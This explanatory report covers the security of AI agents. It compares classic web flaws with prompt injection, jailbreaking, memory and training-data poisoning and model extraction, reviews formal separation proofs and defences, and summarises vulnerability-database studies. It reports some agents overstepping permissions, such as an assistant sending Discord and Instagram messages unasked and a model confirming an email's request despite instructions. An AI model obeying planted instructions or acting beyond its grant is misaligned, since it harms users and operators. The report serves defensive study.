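# How AI agents add new kinds of attack to ordinary application vulnerabilities

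## What an AI agent is made of and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. It can search a mailbox, change a database, run code or place an order, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text. The agent usually acts with access rights that belong to its user or to the company that runs it.

Attacks on agents fall into three groups. The first exploits classic vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code, configuration or access control that an attacker can use without involving a model. Agents have these flaws because they consist largely of ordinary web software. AI-specific attacks exploit what a model learned in training or how it interprets its input. Combined attacks require a manipulated model and either a classic vulnerability or an excessive permission. Security engineers have well-tested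 fixes for nearly every classic vulnerability but only partial defenses against model manipulation, and the evidence on how much damage manipulation adds varies in quality.

### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical food wholesaler gives its sales staff an AI assistant that reads a shared mailbox, queries the customer database and sends mail. The assistant's core is a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. The wholesaler most likely rents the model from a provider and builds or buys the rest.

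The rest is conventional software. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) define agents as hybrids of traditional programs and AI models. One difference they describe is that an agent's model works out the order of operations from the task and the text it reads along the way, whereas in older software a programmer normally fixes that order in advance.

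A model's context is all the text it reads before it answers. For the office assistant, this includes the wholesaler's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, documents, earlier results and saved notes.

To do something like open a mailbox, the model needs a tool, which is a function the agent can call. The model writes a request that names the tool and gives details such as a search term. Ordinary code then runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), describes the whole process as a loop of planning, choosing a tool, running it and updating the agent's state. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to go on.

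Memory carries information from one step, or one day, to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes the running conversation, notes that last for one session, long-term notes, and learned patterns of tool use. The office assistant might keep a long-term note that a certain customer wants invoices in euros. A retrieval store holds documents, here contracts and price lists. Software converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then copies the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's into the context.

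Many agents also use components that other people wrote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, along with a written description of each. The descriptions go into the context so that the model can choose among the tools. Installable skills are packages of written instructions, often with small scripts, that users add to equip an agent for a particular job.

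Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that the agent's tools use to log in to the mail system and the database. The user session is the application's record that a browser belongs to a particular logged-in employee. The two can carry very different rights. A saleswoman may be allowed to see only the customers in her own region, while the database tool logs in with one service account that can see them all.

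### Classic vulnerabilities and their fixes

Two public lists give security engineers a common vocabulary. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started the CVE list of individual software vulnerabilities in 1999 and the CWE list of types of weakness in 2006. CWE has grown to nearly 1,000 entries. SQL injection is CWE-89, for example, while a specific SQL injection flaw in a product gets its own CVE number. MITRE's *New to CWE* explains that CWE entries use CVE records as real-world examples. MITRE also drew its 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses from the types behind 39,080 CVE records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

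The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), the third recurring name, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of risks for web, language-model and agent applications. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) takes eight of its ten categories from test data on more than 2.8 million applications. Practitioners choose the other two in a survey, because automated tests can lag years behind new kinds of flaw.

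MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) includes every flaw described below except session hijacking.

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A program has a SQL injection flaw if it builds a query by joining its own text to whatever the user typed, because the user can then type SQL that changes what the query does. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the developer writes the SQL first and passes the user's value in separately. The database then "will always distinguish between code and data", according to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*.

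Command injection is the same mistake at the operating system level. The program pastes user input into a system command, and the operating system also runs whatever the attacker appended. Teaching slides from the University of Porto recommend not calling the operating system's command line. A program that must call it should run with the lowest privileges it needs and accept only input in a strict format, because blocking a list of dangerous characters tends to leave loopholes.

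In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker's script gets into a page of a legitimate site and runs in the visitor's browser with that site's authority. Course notes from Rutgers University distinguish reflected XSS, where the script travels in a link that the victim clicks, from stored XSS, where the site saves the script (in a forum comment, for example) and serves it to every later visitor. The main fix is to encode text on output so that the browser displays it instead of executing it. For sites that let users write formatted text, OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends a library that strips out dangerous markup.

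Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits the fact that browsers attach a site's login cookie to requests for that site, even when a page on another site triggered them. A hostile page can submit a bank's transfer form through a logged-in customer's browser without the attacker needing to see the cookie. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* describes the usual defence, in which the server puts an unpredictable token into its own pages and rejects any state-changing request that arrives without it.

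In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker supplies an address and a server fetches it from inside the company's network, which the attacker cannot reach directly. In cloud hosting, the attacker is often after credentials, because cloud machines can obtain theirs from a metadata service that responds only to local requests. *Server-Side Request Forgery Exposes Data of Technology, Industrial and Media Organizations*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how SSRF makes that service reachable from the internet. Radical Notion's *What is SSRF (server-side request forgery)?* gives the standard fix, which is to allow only listed destinations and block internal addresses.

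Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to expose, typically by supplying a file name that contains references to the parent folder. The program should work out the full path before opening the file and refuse any path outside the permitted folder.

Programs often save a complex object as a string of bytes and rebuild it later, which is called deserialization. This is unsafe with some formats because they allow the bytes to specify code that runs during the rebuilding, so whoever supplies the bytes can run code on the machine. Developers avoid this by accepting only plain data formats from outside, or by checking a cryptographic signature before they rebuild anything.

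An application has broken access control when it does not check whether users are allowed to do what they request. In an example from the Rutgers notes, a student viewing submission 1042 changes the number in the address to 1043 and sees somebody else's work. The server has to check authorisation on every request, regardless of what the page in the browser does or hides.

Session hijacking means taking over an existing login. After login, the server gives the browser a session identifier, and anyone who holds it can act as that user. Sites make identifiers unpredictable, let them expire, and cancel them at logout. They also set flags on the cookie that holds the identifier, so that the browser won't send it over unencrypted connections or let scripts read it. These flags don't stop an injected script from sending requests from the victim's browser, which attaches the cookie automatically.

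### Attacks on the model

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker gives a model instructions that change its behaviour against its operator's intent. In the direct form, the attacker is a user who types the instructions, and the victim is normally the company that runs the agent. In the indirect form, an outsider plants the instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often a user who asked for something harmless. Kim and colleagues regard this outsider as the most constrained of the adversaries they consider, but still highly realistic, because the attack requires no access to the agent.

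Chu describes the underlying fault as an inversion of trust. Instructions from the developer should outrank those from the operator, then come the user's, and text from the environment should come last. Most agents in practice treat what their tools bring back as if it were authoritative. (Why a model does not hold instructions and data apart is a matter of how it processes text.)

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its safety training or rules are meant to prevent. The attacker is the user and the immediate target is the limits set by the model's provider, but the victims may be third parties, for instance when the answer helps with a fraud. Jailbreaking is better kept separate from prompt injection, although writers often combine them; Dehghantanha counts jailbreaks as a form of direct prompt injection. The problem with a jailbreak is what it requests, whereas a prompt injection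 may request something permissible, such as forwarding an invoice, when the person giving the order has no right to do so. A model that reliably refused every dangerous request could still forward the invoice. An attacker can also use both at once by planting a jailbreak in a document.

Data poisoning means planting content in training data, in a retrieval store or in an agent's memory to change later behaviour. The attacker might be a supplier of data or models, an insider, or the author of a document that the agent takes in, and the victims are the people who use the agent afterwards. Poisoning differs from other manipulation because its effect is delayed. Chu points out that when an attacker plants a note in long-term memory in one session and it takes effect in another, neither session contains evidence of both events. With poisoned training data there is no note to find, and the model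 may behave normally until some trigger appears.

The surveys disagree about how hard memory poisoning is. Kim and colleagues assign it to an internal adversary with access to the agent's components, which they consider less practical. Chu describes a document from a routine web search corrupting long-term memory, which requires no inside access. Both can be right, depending on the agent's design. If the agent writes its own notes from whatever it reads, an outsider can poison its memory through that content.

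Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. The attacker is a customer or competitor, and the victim is the company that owns the model. This attack is less closely tied to agents than the others. Kim and colleagues leave attacks on a model's internals out of their survey because, they argue, agents do not make them fundamentally worse. They do note a related theft that concerns agents directly, in which an attacker extracts the system prompt, tool descriptions and configuration that a developer regards as proprietary.

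### Combined attacks

Two older ideas explain most combined attacks. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Excessive agency means an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. This makes a confused deputy more dangerous.

In privilege escalation, an outsider or a low-ranking user gets the agent to do something only the agent has the right to do. Dehghantanha gives the example of an attacker who starts with only text input and ends up executing code on the host machine. The victim is the organisation whose rights the agent holds.

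Session hijacking reappears in this group when a manipulated model exposes a session identifier or access token, or passes along a script that acts within the user's logged-in session. The attacker is again usually an outsider, and the victim is the user they impersonate.

As Unit 42 uses the term, tool abuse means that an attacker either gets the agent to perform an unintended action with a sound tool or sends hostile input through the agent to a flawed one. Both attacks harm whoever owns the data or systems behind the tool.

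To test how general such attacks are, Unit 42 built the same investment assistant on two open-source agent frameworks and ran nine attack scenarios against both versions. Most of the weaknesses were largely independent of the framework, and Unit 42 attributes them to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools. In one scenario, a user carries out SSRF through the conversation by asking the assistant to read a page on the company's internal network, which its web reader then does. In another, a user obtains a different customer's data by altering a reference. That failure is hard to attribute to the model, and the only remedy Unit 42 lists is to scan the tool for vulnerabilities. Unit 42 concludes that attackers do not always need prompt injection to compromise an agent, so some attacks described as AI attacks exploit ordinary application vulnerabilities.

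### One request through the office assistant

Ines, who works in sales at the wholesaler, types a harmless request asking the assistant to check whether Harbour Foods has answered an offer and, if so, to send them the current terms for their account. Her browser sends the request to the application with her session cookie. No model has been involved yet, so only classic flaws matter. An attacker could be using Ines's stolen session identifier, or a page in another tab could have forged the request.

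The application now assembles the context from the company's instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, any installed skills, the assistant's notes and Ines's sentence. If Ines were the attacker, she could use direct prompt injection or jailbreaking at this point. Kim and colleagues also list tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's name or description. Those instructions, and any relevant note that someone planted in the assistant's memory earlier, are in the context before the assistant opens any messages.

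The model requests a mailbox search, and the mail tool returns the reply from Harbour Foods. Anyone who knows the address can send email to that mailbox, so it is probably the easiest route for indirect prompt injection.

The agent then looks up the customer in the database, using the name exactly as it appears in the email. A tool that pastes the name straight into a query has a SQL injection flaw. A tool that uses the service account, which can see everything, and never checks what Ines may see has broken access control, and a planted instruction to fetch another customer's record would turn that flaw into privilege escalation. The agent gets the current terms from the retrieval store. Dehghantanha warns that a store without access rules can return documents the user has no right to read. A poisoned price list could do harm just by containing a wrong figure, even without a planted instruction.

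The assistant then sends its mail and reports back to Ines. Tool abuse at this step would mean emailing customer records to a stranger. If the web page displays the report without encoding it, a script from the email could run in Ines's browser and act in her session. If the assistant saves a summary to memory, planted text may carry over into next week's work. Model extraction is not part of this sequence because it takes a long series of queries to the provider's model, and the wholesaler might never notice it.

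### The nearest classic relatives

Chu argues formally that a defence reading only one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack that stays entirely within another. The proof depends on defining the layers so that they share no inputs, whereas a real product may well have controls that monitor several layers at once. The argument still applies to the office assistant. A parameterised query keeps hostile SQL out of the customer database, but it does not stop an email from leading the model to request a well-formed query for the wrong customer.

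The comparisons below are useful mostly for showing how attacks on AI agents differ from attacks on ordinary applications. Jailbreaking is most like evading a web application firewall, a filter that blocks known attack strings. OWASP advises against relying on such filters to prevent XSS, because people keep finding ways around them and they don't fix the underlying flaw.

| AI-specific attack | Nearest classic relative | What they share | Where the likeness ends |
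|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | SQL injection | Outside text lands where the system treats it as an instruction | A parameterised query settles beforehand which part is code; a model's context has no such partition |
| Indirect prompt injection in particular | Cross-site request forgery | A stranger's content sets off an action under the victim's authority | A token can prove which site's page sent a request; a tool call carries no proof of which sentence in the context led to it |
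| Jailbreaking | Evading a web application firewall | The attacker rewords the input until it gets past | Developers can repair the flaw behind a firewall; a model's refusals are learned behaviour, with no single line of code to correct |
| Memory poisoning | Stored cross-site scripting | The attacker plants something once, and it later affects people who did nothing unusual | Encoding turns a script into harmless text; a poisoned note is already plain text, and it works only if the agent retrieves it and the model acts on it |
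| Poisoned training data | A tampered software package | The harm arrives through a supplier | Engineers can inspect and remove a package; the effect of poisoned text is spread through the model's parameters |
| Model extraction | Scraping and reverse engineering | The attacker makes a copy through access that looks legitimate | Scraping copies records exactly; extraction often yields a second model that only behaves like the first |

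## Why a language model does not separate instructions from data

Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database can parse the command before it receives any data. A language model has no such step, which is the theoretical reason to treat prompt injection as a different kind of flaw.

### How a database fixes the command first

Suppose the wholesaler's database tool looks up a customer by name. In the unsafe version, the program joins its own SQL to the name from the email and sends the database a single string. A PostgreSQL server parses a string sent this way and executes it immediately, according to the *Overview* of its communication protocol. Nothing in the string marks where the programmer's text ends and the name begins. Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, trace the problem to building queries without regard for the structure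 of the query language.

The parameterised version has three steps:

1. Parse. The program sends the query with a placeholder where the name will go. The server analyses it and stores the result, called a prepared statement, which it cannot run yet because a value is missing.
2. Bind. The program sends the name, and the server puts it in the empty slot.
3. Execute. The server runs the completed statement.

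The server parses the query before it receives the name, so the name cannot add a condition or a second command, whatever characters it contains. The server searches for a customer with that name.

OWASP notes that placeholders cannot stand for table names, column names or the sort order, so developers have to check those against a list of permitted values. Applications still need access control to determine who may run a well-formed query.

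### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and ‖ means that the program joins the two strings. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. The office assistant's requests to its mail tool are generated the same way.

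Inside the model, an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A given token gets the same vector whether it came from the system prompt or from Harbour Foods. A mechanism called attention then updates each position with a weighted sum of information from other positions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum into two parts:

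new state = Σ (trusted positions) αⱼWhⱼ + Σ (untrusted positions) αⱼWhⱼ

Here hⱼ is the vector at position j, W is a learned matrix and αⱼ is the weight that position receives. Both parts end up in the same vector, and later layers use it to determine whether to call a tool. Setting the untrusted part to zero would stop the injection, but the assistant could no longer read the email.

Developers try to mark the boundary between instructions and data by wrapping each part of the context in role tags, which label it as system, user or tool text. However, the tags are tokens in the same stream, and an attacker may be able to forge them. Even genuine tags can have little effect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the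 probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probes to a gardening conversation in the open model gpt-oss-20b. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text. Style had more effect than the tags, which would explain why a model can treat a planted command that sounds like a user as if it came from the user.

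### The NCSC's argument

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the practical version of this argument on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He is mainly concerned about experienced web developers who assume that prompt injection is SQL injection in a new place and expect an equivalent fix.

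David C argues that defences against SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows can separate data from instructions because the machine processes the two differently. In a language model, however, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can detect injection attempts, train a model to give priority to real instructions, or mark which text is data, but these methods all impose a distinction that the technology does not inherently have. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and using ordinary code to limit what it can do. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

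Next-token prediction alone does not establish this conclusion, because a model could in principle learn to ignore every planted instruction, as it learns many other regularities from the same stream. But that separation would be learned behaviour, and nobody could confirm it for all inputs the way an engineer can confirm that a parser finishes before the data arrives. David C allows for this by writing "may never" and "a good chance".

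### Hardy's compiler

The deputy in that phrase comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code, had a licence to write files in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

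Hardy rejects the obvious checks. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It could not refuse the system directory either, because some users had legitimate access to it. Blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not tell the operating system which one a given write relied on.

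His remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for that file and so cannot give one to the compiler.

This works because the compiler's code is fixed. The line that writes debugging output always uses the user's capability, whatever the user types. In an agent, the model chooses which capability to use based on input that includes the attacker's text. An office assistant with separate capabilities for reading customer records and sending mail can still misuse both for a stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that authority in agent systems is spread across people, services and subagents. In its example, a user authorises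 an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains a planted payment request. The agent passes the request, but not the read-only restriction, to a finance agent. The payment service receives a valid credential and has no way to detect that an email caused the request.

What an attacker can do also depends on whose rights the agent uses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formalises a case in which an employee without access to the HR database asks the agent for everyone's salary. Running the agent with the user's own rights prevents that, but not an indirect injection that needs only those rights. Ines is allowed to read her customers' records and send mail, so an injection could make the agent mail those records to an attacker.

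*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and limits an agent to the rights shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. This helps against a planted email only if its sender counts as part of the chain. David C recommends such a rule, under which a model drops to the privileges of any party whose text it processes. The office assistant would then lose its database and mail tools when it opened the reply from Harbour Foods. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes the rule's author as acknowledging that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

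### When the same sentence is an attack and a request

A database should never run a customer's name as SQL, but people often want an agent to follow instructions in the text it reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Trust in the source also matters, because an email asking for details of a stock market listing may be routine from a colleague but an attack from somebody else.

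Even perfect knowledge of where each token came from would therefore not be enough, because the system would also need to know what the user had authorised. Chang and colleagues build a taxonomy of nine dimensions on this point. They add that insiders can attack from trusted accounts and that source labels can be wrong, for instance when the system retrieves a poisoned memory as trusted guidance.

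A model can mistake data for instructions even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (2024), Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues simulated an email client and told its model never to act on requests found in emails. When a friendly message about a team event asked for a confirmation, the model sent one. Conversely, *PIShield* (2025) states that its prompt injection detector may raise false alarms when data legitimately contains instructions. A parameterised query avoids this ambiguity because the database should always treat the values passed to it as data.

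### What the formal results prove

Zverev and colleagues supply a definition of separation. Take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short extra instruction. Let g(a, b) be the model's distribution of outputs when a is its instruction and b is its data. The separation score is the average value of

D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how much two distributions differ. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores zero, because moving the probe changes nothing. To estimate separation in practice, the researchers hid questions in data. In one case the model had to classify the sentiment of a business text that also asked what a group of crows is called, and the word "murder" in the output showed that the model had answered the question. None of the models they tested, which are now old, achieved high separation. This measures a weakness in particular models and does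 not prove that later ones must share it.

Pant and colleagues attempt the general proof. They assume that trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal processing, that no unforgeable tag distinguishes them, and that decisions about refusals, tools and memory depend on that processing. They test whether these decisions stay the same, as they should, when someone rewrites the untrusted text in another form with the same meaning.

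Their proof has three parts. First, when both origins of an internal state are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the origin is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Any overlap therefore makes some errors unavoidable. Second, untrusted text reaches the decision through the shared sum described above. Third, training covers only finitely many wordings, while an attacker can choose from infinitely many. Together, these imply that nothing inside the shared processing can guarantee the property.

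The result is narrower than the paper's claim that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible. A model that obeyed planted commands however they were worded would satisfy the property, because rewording would not change its behaviour. The third part also shows only that training does not guarantee correct behaviour on unseen wordings, not that a given model fails on one. For actual failures, Pant and colleagues cite published attacks in which a meaningless string of characters makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

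A second proof concerns wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that a wrapper cannot have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- It is complete, so every output scores below a chosen danger threshold.

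If a prompt changes gradually from safe to unsafe, a wrapper that leaves every safe version unchanged must, by continuity, also leave unchanged the first version that reaches the threshold, so that version gets through. The team checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The proof assumes that prompts form a connected space, although real prompts are separate strings of characters. For finite sets of prompts, the team proves that a complete wrapper must turn some different prompts into the same one and so lose information. The basic theorem guarantees only that a borderline prompt gets through. Extending the result to a larger unsafe region requires further assumptions about how steeply the danger score rises. None of these results apply to training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on outputs, or filters that reject a prompt outright.

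Proofs of this kind can rule out a complete fix within a defined class of defences, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed or how much damage they do. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, both models refused the harmful request every time. A flaw can also cause harm when it is fixable. According to David C, SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010 because few websites had dealt with the risk, even though a complete fix was possible.

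### Training and outside enforcement

The proofs do not rule out using training to make attacks rarer. Zverev and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) could improve separation but made models somewhat less useful. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), who propose a competing kind of defence in *A2AS*, object that developers must repeat such training as attacks change and that companies using someone else's model cannot do it themselves.

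*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture itself, giving instructions and data separate embeddings so that the same word has a different vector in each role. Pant and colleagues regard this as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. That seems generous, since attention can still combine the two kinds of vector, and later layers have to learn to treat them differently.

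The stronger reply is to have code outside the model decide which actions are allowed, and Pant and colleagues explicitly exempt such external policy engines from their theorem. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) adapts Hardy's capabilities for this purpose. The model can only propose an action, which separate code checks against a grant that lists the permitted purpose, types of data, operations and destinations. An agent that delegates work can pass on only rights it already has. A planted instruction may still change what the model proposes, but it cannot add a destination to the grant.

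This protection depends on someone having written the grant and labelled the data correctly. It also has a limit, which Tran-Truong and colleagues prove. A monitor that ignores the content and volume of messages must treat a harmless message and a secret one identically whenever their labels, purpose and destination match. An attacker who can see an authorised destination can therefore receive secrets through it. For example, the office assistant has permission to send Harbour Foods the terms for its account. If the lowest price the wholesaler would accept is in the same record under the same label, the monitor will let the assistant send that price to Harbour Foods in response to a planted request.

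## What vulnerability databases record about agent software

Public vulnerability records contain a small number of flaws that depend on a model mistaking data for instructions. Most recorded flaws in agent software are classic vulnerabilities.

A vulnerability record typically lists the affected product and versions, describes the flaw, rates its severity and gives one or more CWE labels for the type of weakness. Three studies from 2026 counted weaknesses in different collections of reports, and their totals depend heavily on which reports each included.

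### The most common weaknesses

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined security advisories, which are published notices of flaws, from the code-hosting site GitHub. They searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". This produced 295 advisories about 133 software packages, with 99 different CWE labels between them. The ten most common labels were:

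| Weakness | CWE number | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 94 | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 502 | 22 |
| Command injection (general) | 77 | 22 |
| Operating system command injection | 78 | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting | 79 | 19 |
| Path traversal | 22 | 18 |
| Inefficient regular expressions | 1333 | 14 |
| Allocation of resources without limits | 770 | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | 400 | 11 |
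| SQL injection | 89 | 11 |

In code injection, a program runs text from an outside source as part of its own code. Regular expressions are search patterns, and an attacker can choose input that makes a badly written one run so long that the program stops responding. Maintainers had already fixed about four-fifths of the flaws when Shifat and colleagues collected the data.

The team found no new class of weakness at the level of code. Their method was unlikely to reveal one, because advisory publishers choose labels from the existing CWE list, and a flaw that fits no entry well tends to get the nearest one. Still, the list has included prompt injection since November 2024, before the study period began, and it is not among the ten most common labels.

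A keyword search misses advisories that use none of the chosen words and includes some irrelevant ones. Of the 295 advisories, 35 concerned packages that have little to do with language models, such as Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs. These do not explain the result, because injection and deserialization were also the most common weaknesses in a random sample of 100 advisories that excluded those packages. Missing authentication was more prominent in that sample than in the full set.

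Reports from users give a different picture. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own machines. It can read files, run commands, send messages and remember things between sessions. The researchers started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. They used two freely downloadable language models to narrow these to 1,218 candidates, then read the candidates and kept 162. They added 180 of the 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

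Annotators then assigned CWE labels to these 342 reports, which gave 521 instances of 59 types of weakness:

| Group | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution, mostly through skills, plugins and dependencies | 61 | 11.7% |
| Badly protected secrets | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network exposure | 22 | 4.2% |
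| Resource consumption | 18 | 3.5% |
| Missing logs, alerts and approvals | 18 | 3.5% |

The percentages are shares of labels rather than reports, which gives Reddit posts more weight than GitHub issues. The average post received two labels and the average issue just over one, so posts supplied 63% of the labels but less than half of the reports. One post, for example, described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, plaintext credentials and poor logging. Posts also tend to lack technical detail, which led the annotators to use broad labels such as "improper access control". This may have enlarged the access group.

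Even so, it makes sense that access control ranks higher here than among the GitHub advisories. An advisory normally describes a defect that a maintainer can fix in the next version of a package. An update may not protect users who leave OpenClaw's gateway open to the internet or connect it to every account they own.

Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could exploit the problems in the reports. Some reports involve no attacker and describe failures of an agent with too much freedom. One user complained that OpenClaw had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck in a retry loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours.

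The filtering could also have missed relevant posts. Akhond and colleagues checked several hundred of the about 24,000 discarded posts and found none that belonged in the study. That sample is too small to rule out a hundred or more missed posts, which would be a large number compared with the 162 they kept, so they treat their counts as lower bounds.

### How many flaws need a model

Neither set of counts separates flaws that depend on a model from other flaws in the same software. For example, an attacker may use path traversal to read files from a chat application's server without sending the model any input. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to make this distinction in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*.

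The study started with the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software, and collected matching records from three databases: the US National Vulnerability Database, GitHub's advisory database and Open Source Vulnerabilities. Merging duplicates left 2,888 vulnerabilities. Five security researchers read the descriptions, demonstrations, discussions and patches, and for candidate flaws they traced the path from the attacker's input to the vulnerable operation. They included a flaw only if exploiting it had to involve a language model, and left out cases with too little evidence.

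Only 41 vulnerabilities qualified, and Ma and colleagues divide them into five types:

| Type | Count | The model's part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | The model writes code or a formula, and the application runs it |
| Generated queries | 7 | The model writes a database query, and the application sends it to the database |
| Agent or tool actions | 7 | The model chooses a tool or fills in its arguments for a privileged action |
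| Rendering of output | 4 | The application displays the model's output as a web page without cleaning it |
| Parsing or dispatch of output | 3 | Code that interprets the model's output handles it unsafely |

A flaw in Langroid, a framework for building agents, is an example of the most common type. An attacker could lead the agent to put a malicious expression into a query plan. A data-analysis library then evaluated the expression, which could let the attacker run commands on the host machine. A flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, one of the most widely used libraries for language models, did not qualify because it took effect before any model had produced output. A crafted model file could run code through unsafe deserialization while the program was loading it.

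The 41 cases are 1.4% of the 2,888 vulnerabilities, but that percentage understates how often agent flaws need a model. The components on huntr range from deep learning frameworks to basic computing software, and the reviewers judged 2,772 of the records to be unrelated to language models. Without those records, the share is 41 of 116, or 35%. The share in an earlier dataset that Ma and colleagues cite is 11 of 1,229 (0.9%). That dataset covers 3,373 components and goes back to 2008, long before anyone was building products on language models.

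The 35% is not a reliable estimate for agents either. Shifat and colleagues found 226 advisories in about a year for packages whose main purpose is to run or coordinate language models, but Ma and colleagues found only 116 relevant records in a dataset covering 2023 to 2025. Either the two lists of packages overlap little, or the five reviewers were much stricter about what counts as related to a language model.

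A third estimate comes from the random sample of 100 advisories. Two of Shifat's colleagues or co-workers on the paper assigned each advisory to one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications:

| OWASP category | Advisories (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
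| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings | 1 |

OWASP's supply-chain category covers risks from compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, but the annotators also used it for ordinary bugs in components that other developers build on. The figure of 44 is therefore not a count of packages that attackers had tampered with. The category appeared most often with the CWE label for operating system command injection, followed by missing authentication. Since every advisory in the sample concerns a package that others install, a broader reading could have put nearly all of them in this category.

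Of the 18 advisories involving prompt injection, 13 also involved improper output handling, excessive agency or both. In one of these 13, an attacker's prompt influenced the arguments of a tool call, the application did not check them, and the tool passed them to an interface that executed commands. In such combined attacks, the damage comes from what the surrounding software does with the model's output.

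Of the 41 vulnerabilities that need a model, 21 (51.2%) have a critical severity rating. Ma and colleagues conclude that these flaws are critical more often than other software flaws, but their abstract and main text give different figures for the gap, so only the direction of the difference is usable. Nearly half of the 41 end with the application running generated code, which tends to get a high severity rating however the attacker causes it. The group is also small, so rating four fewer flaws as critical would lower the share by about ten percentage points.

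### Old weaknesses and a new route

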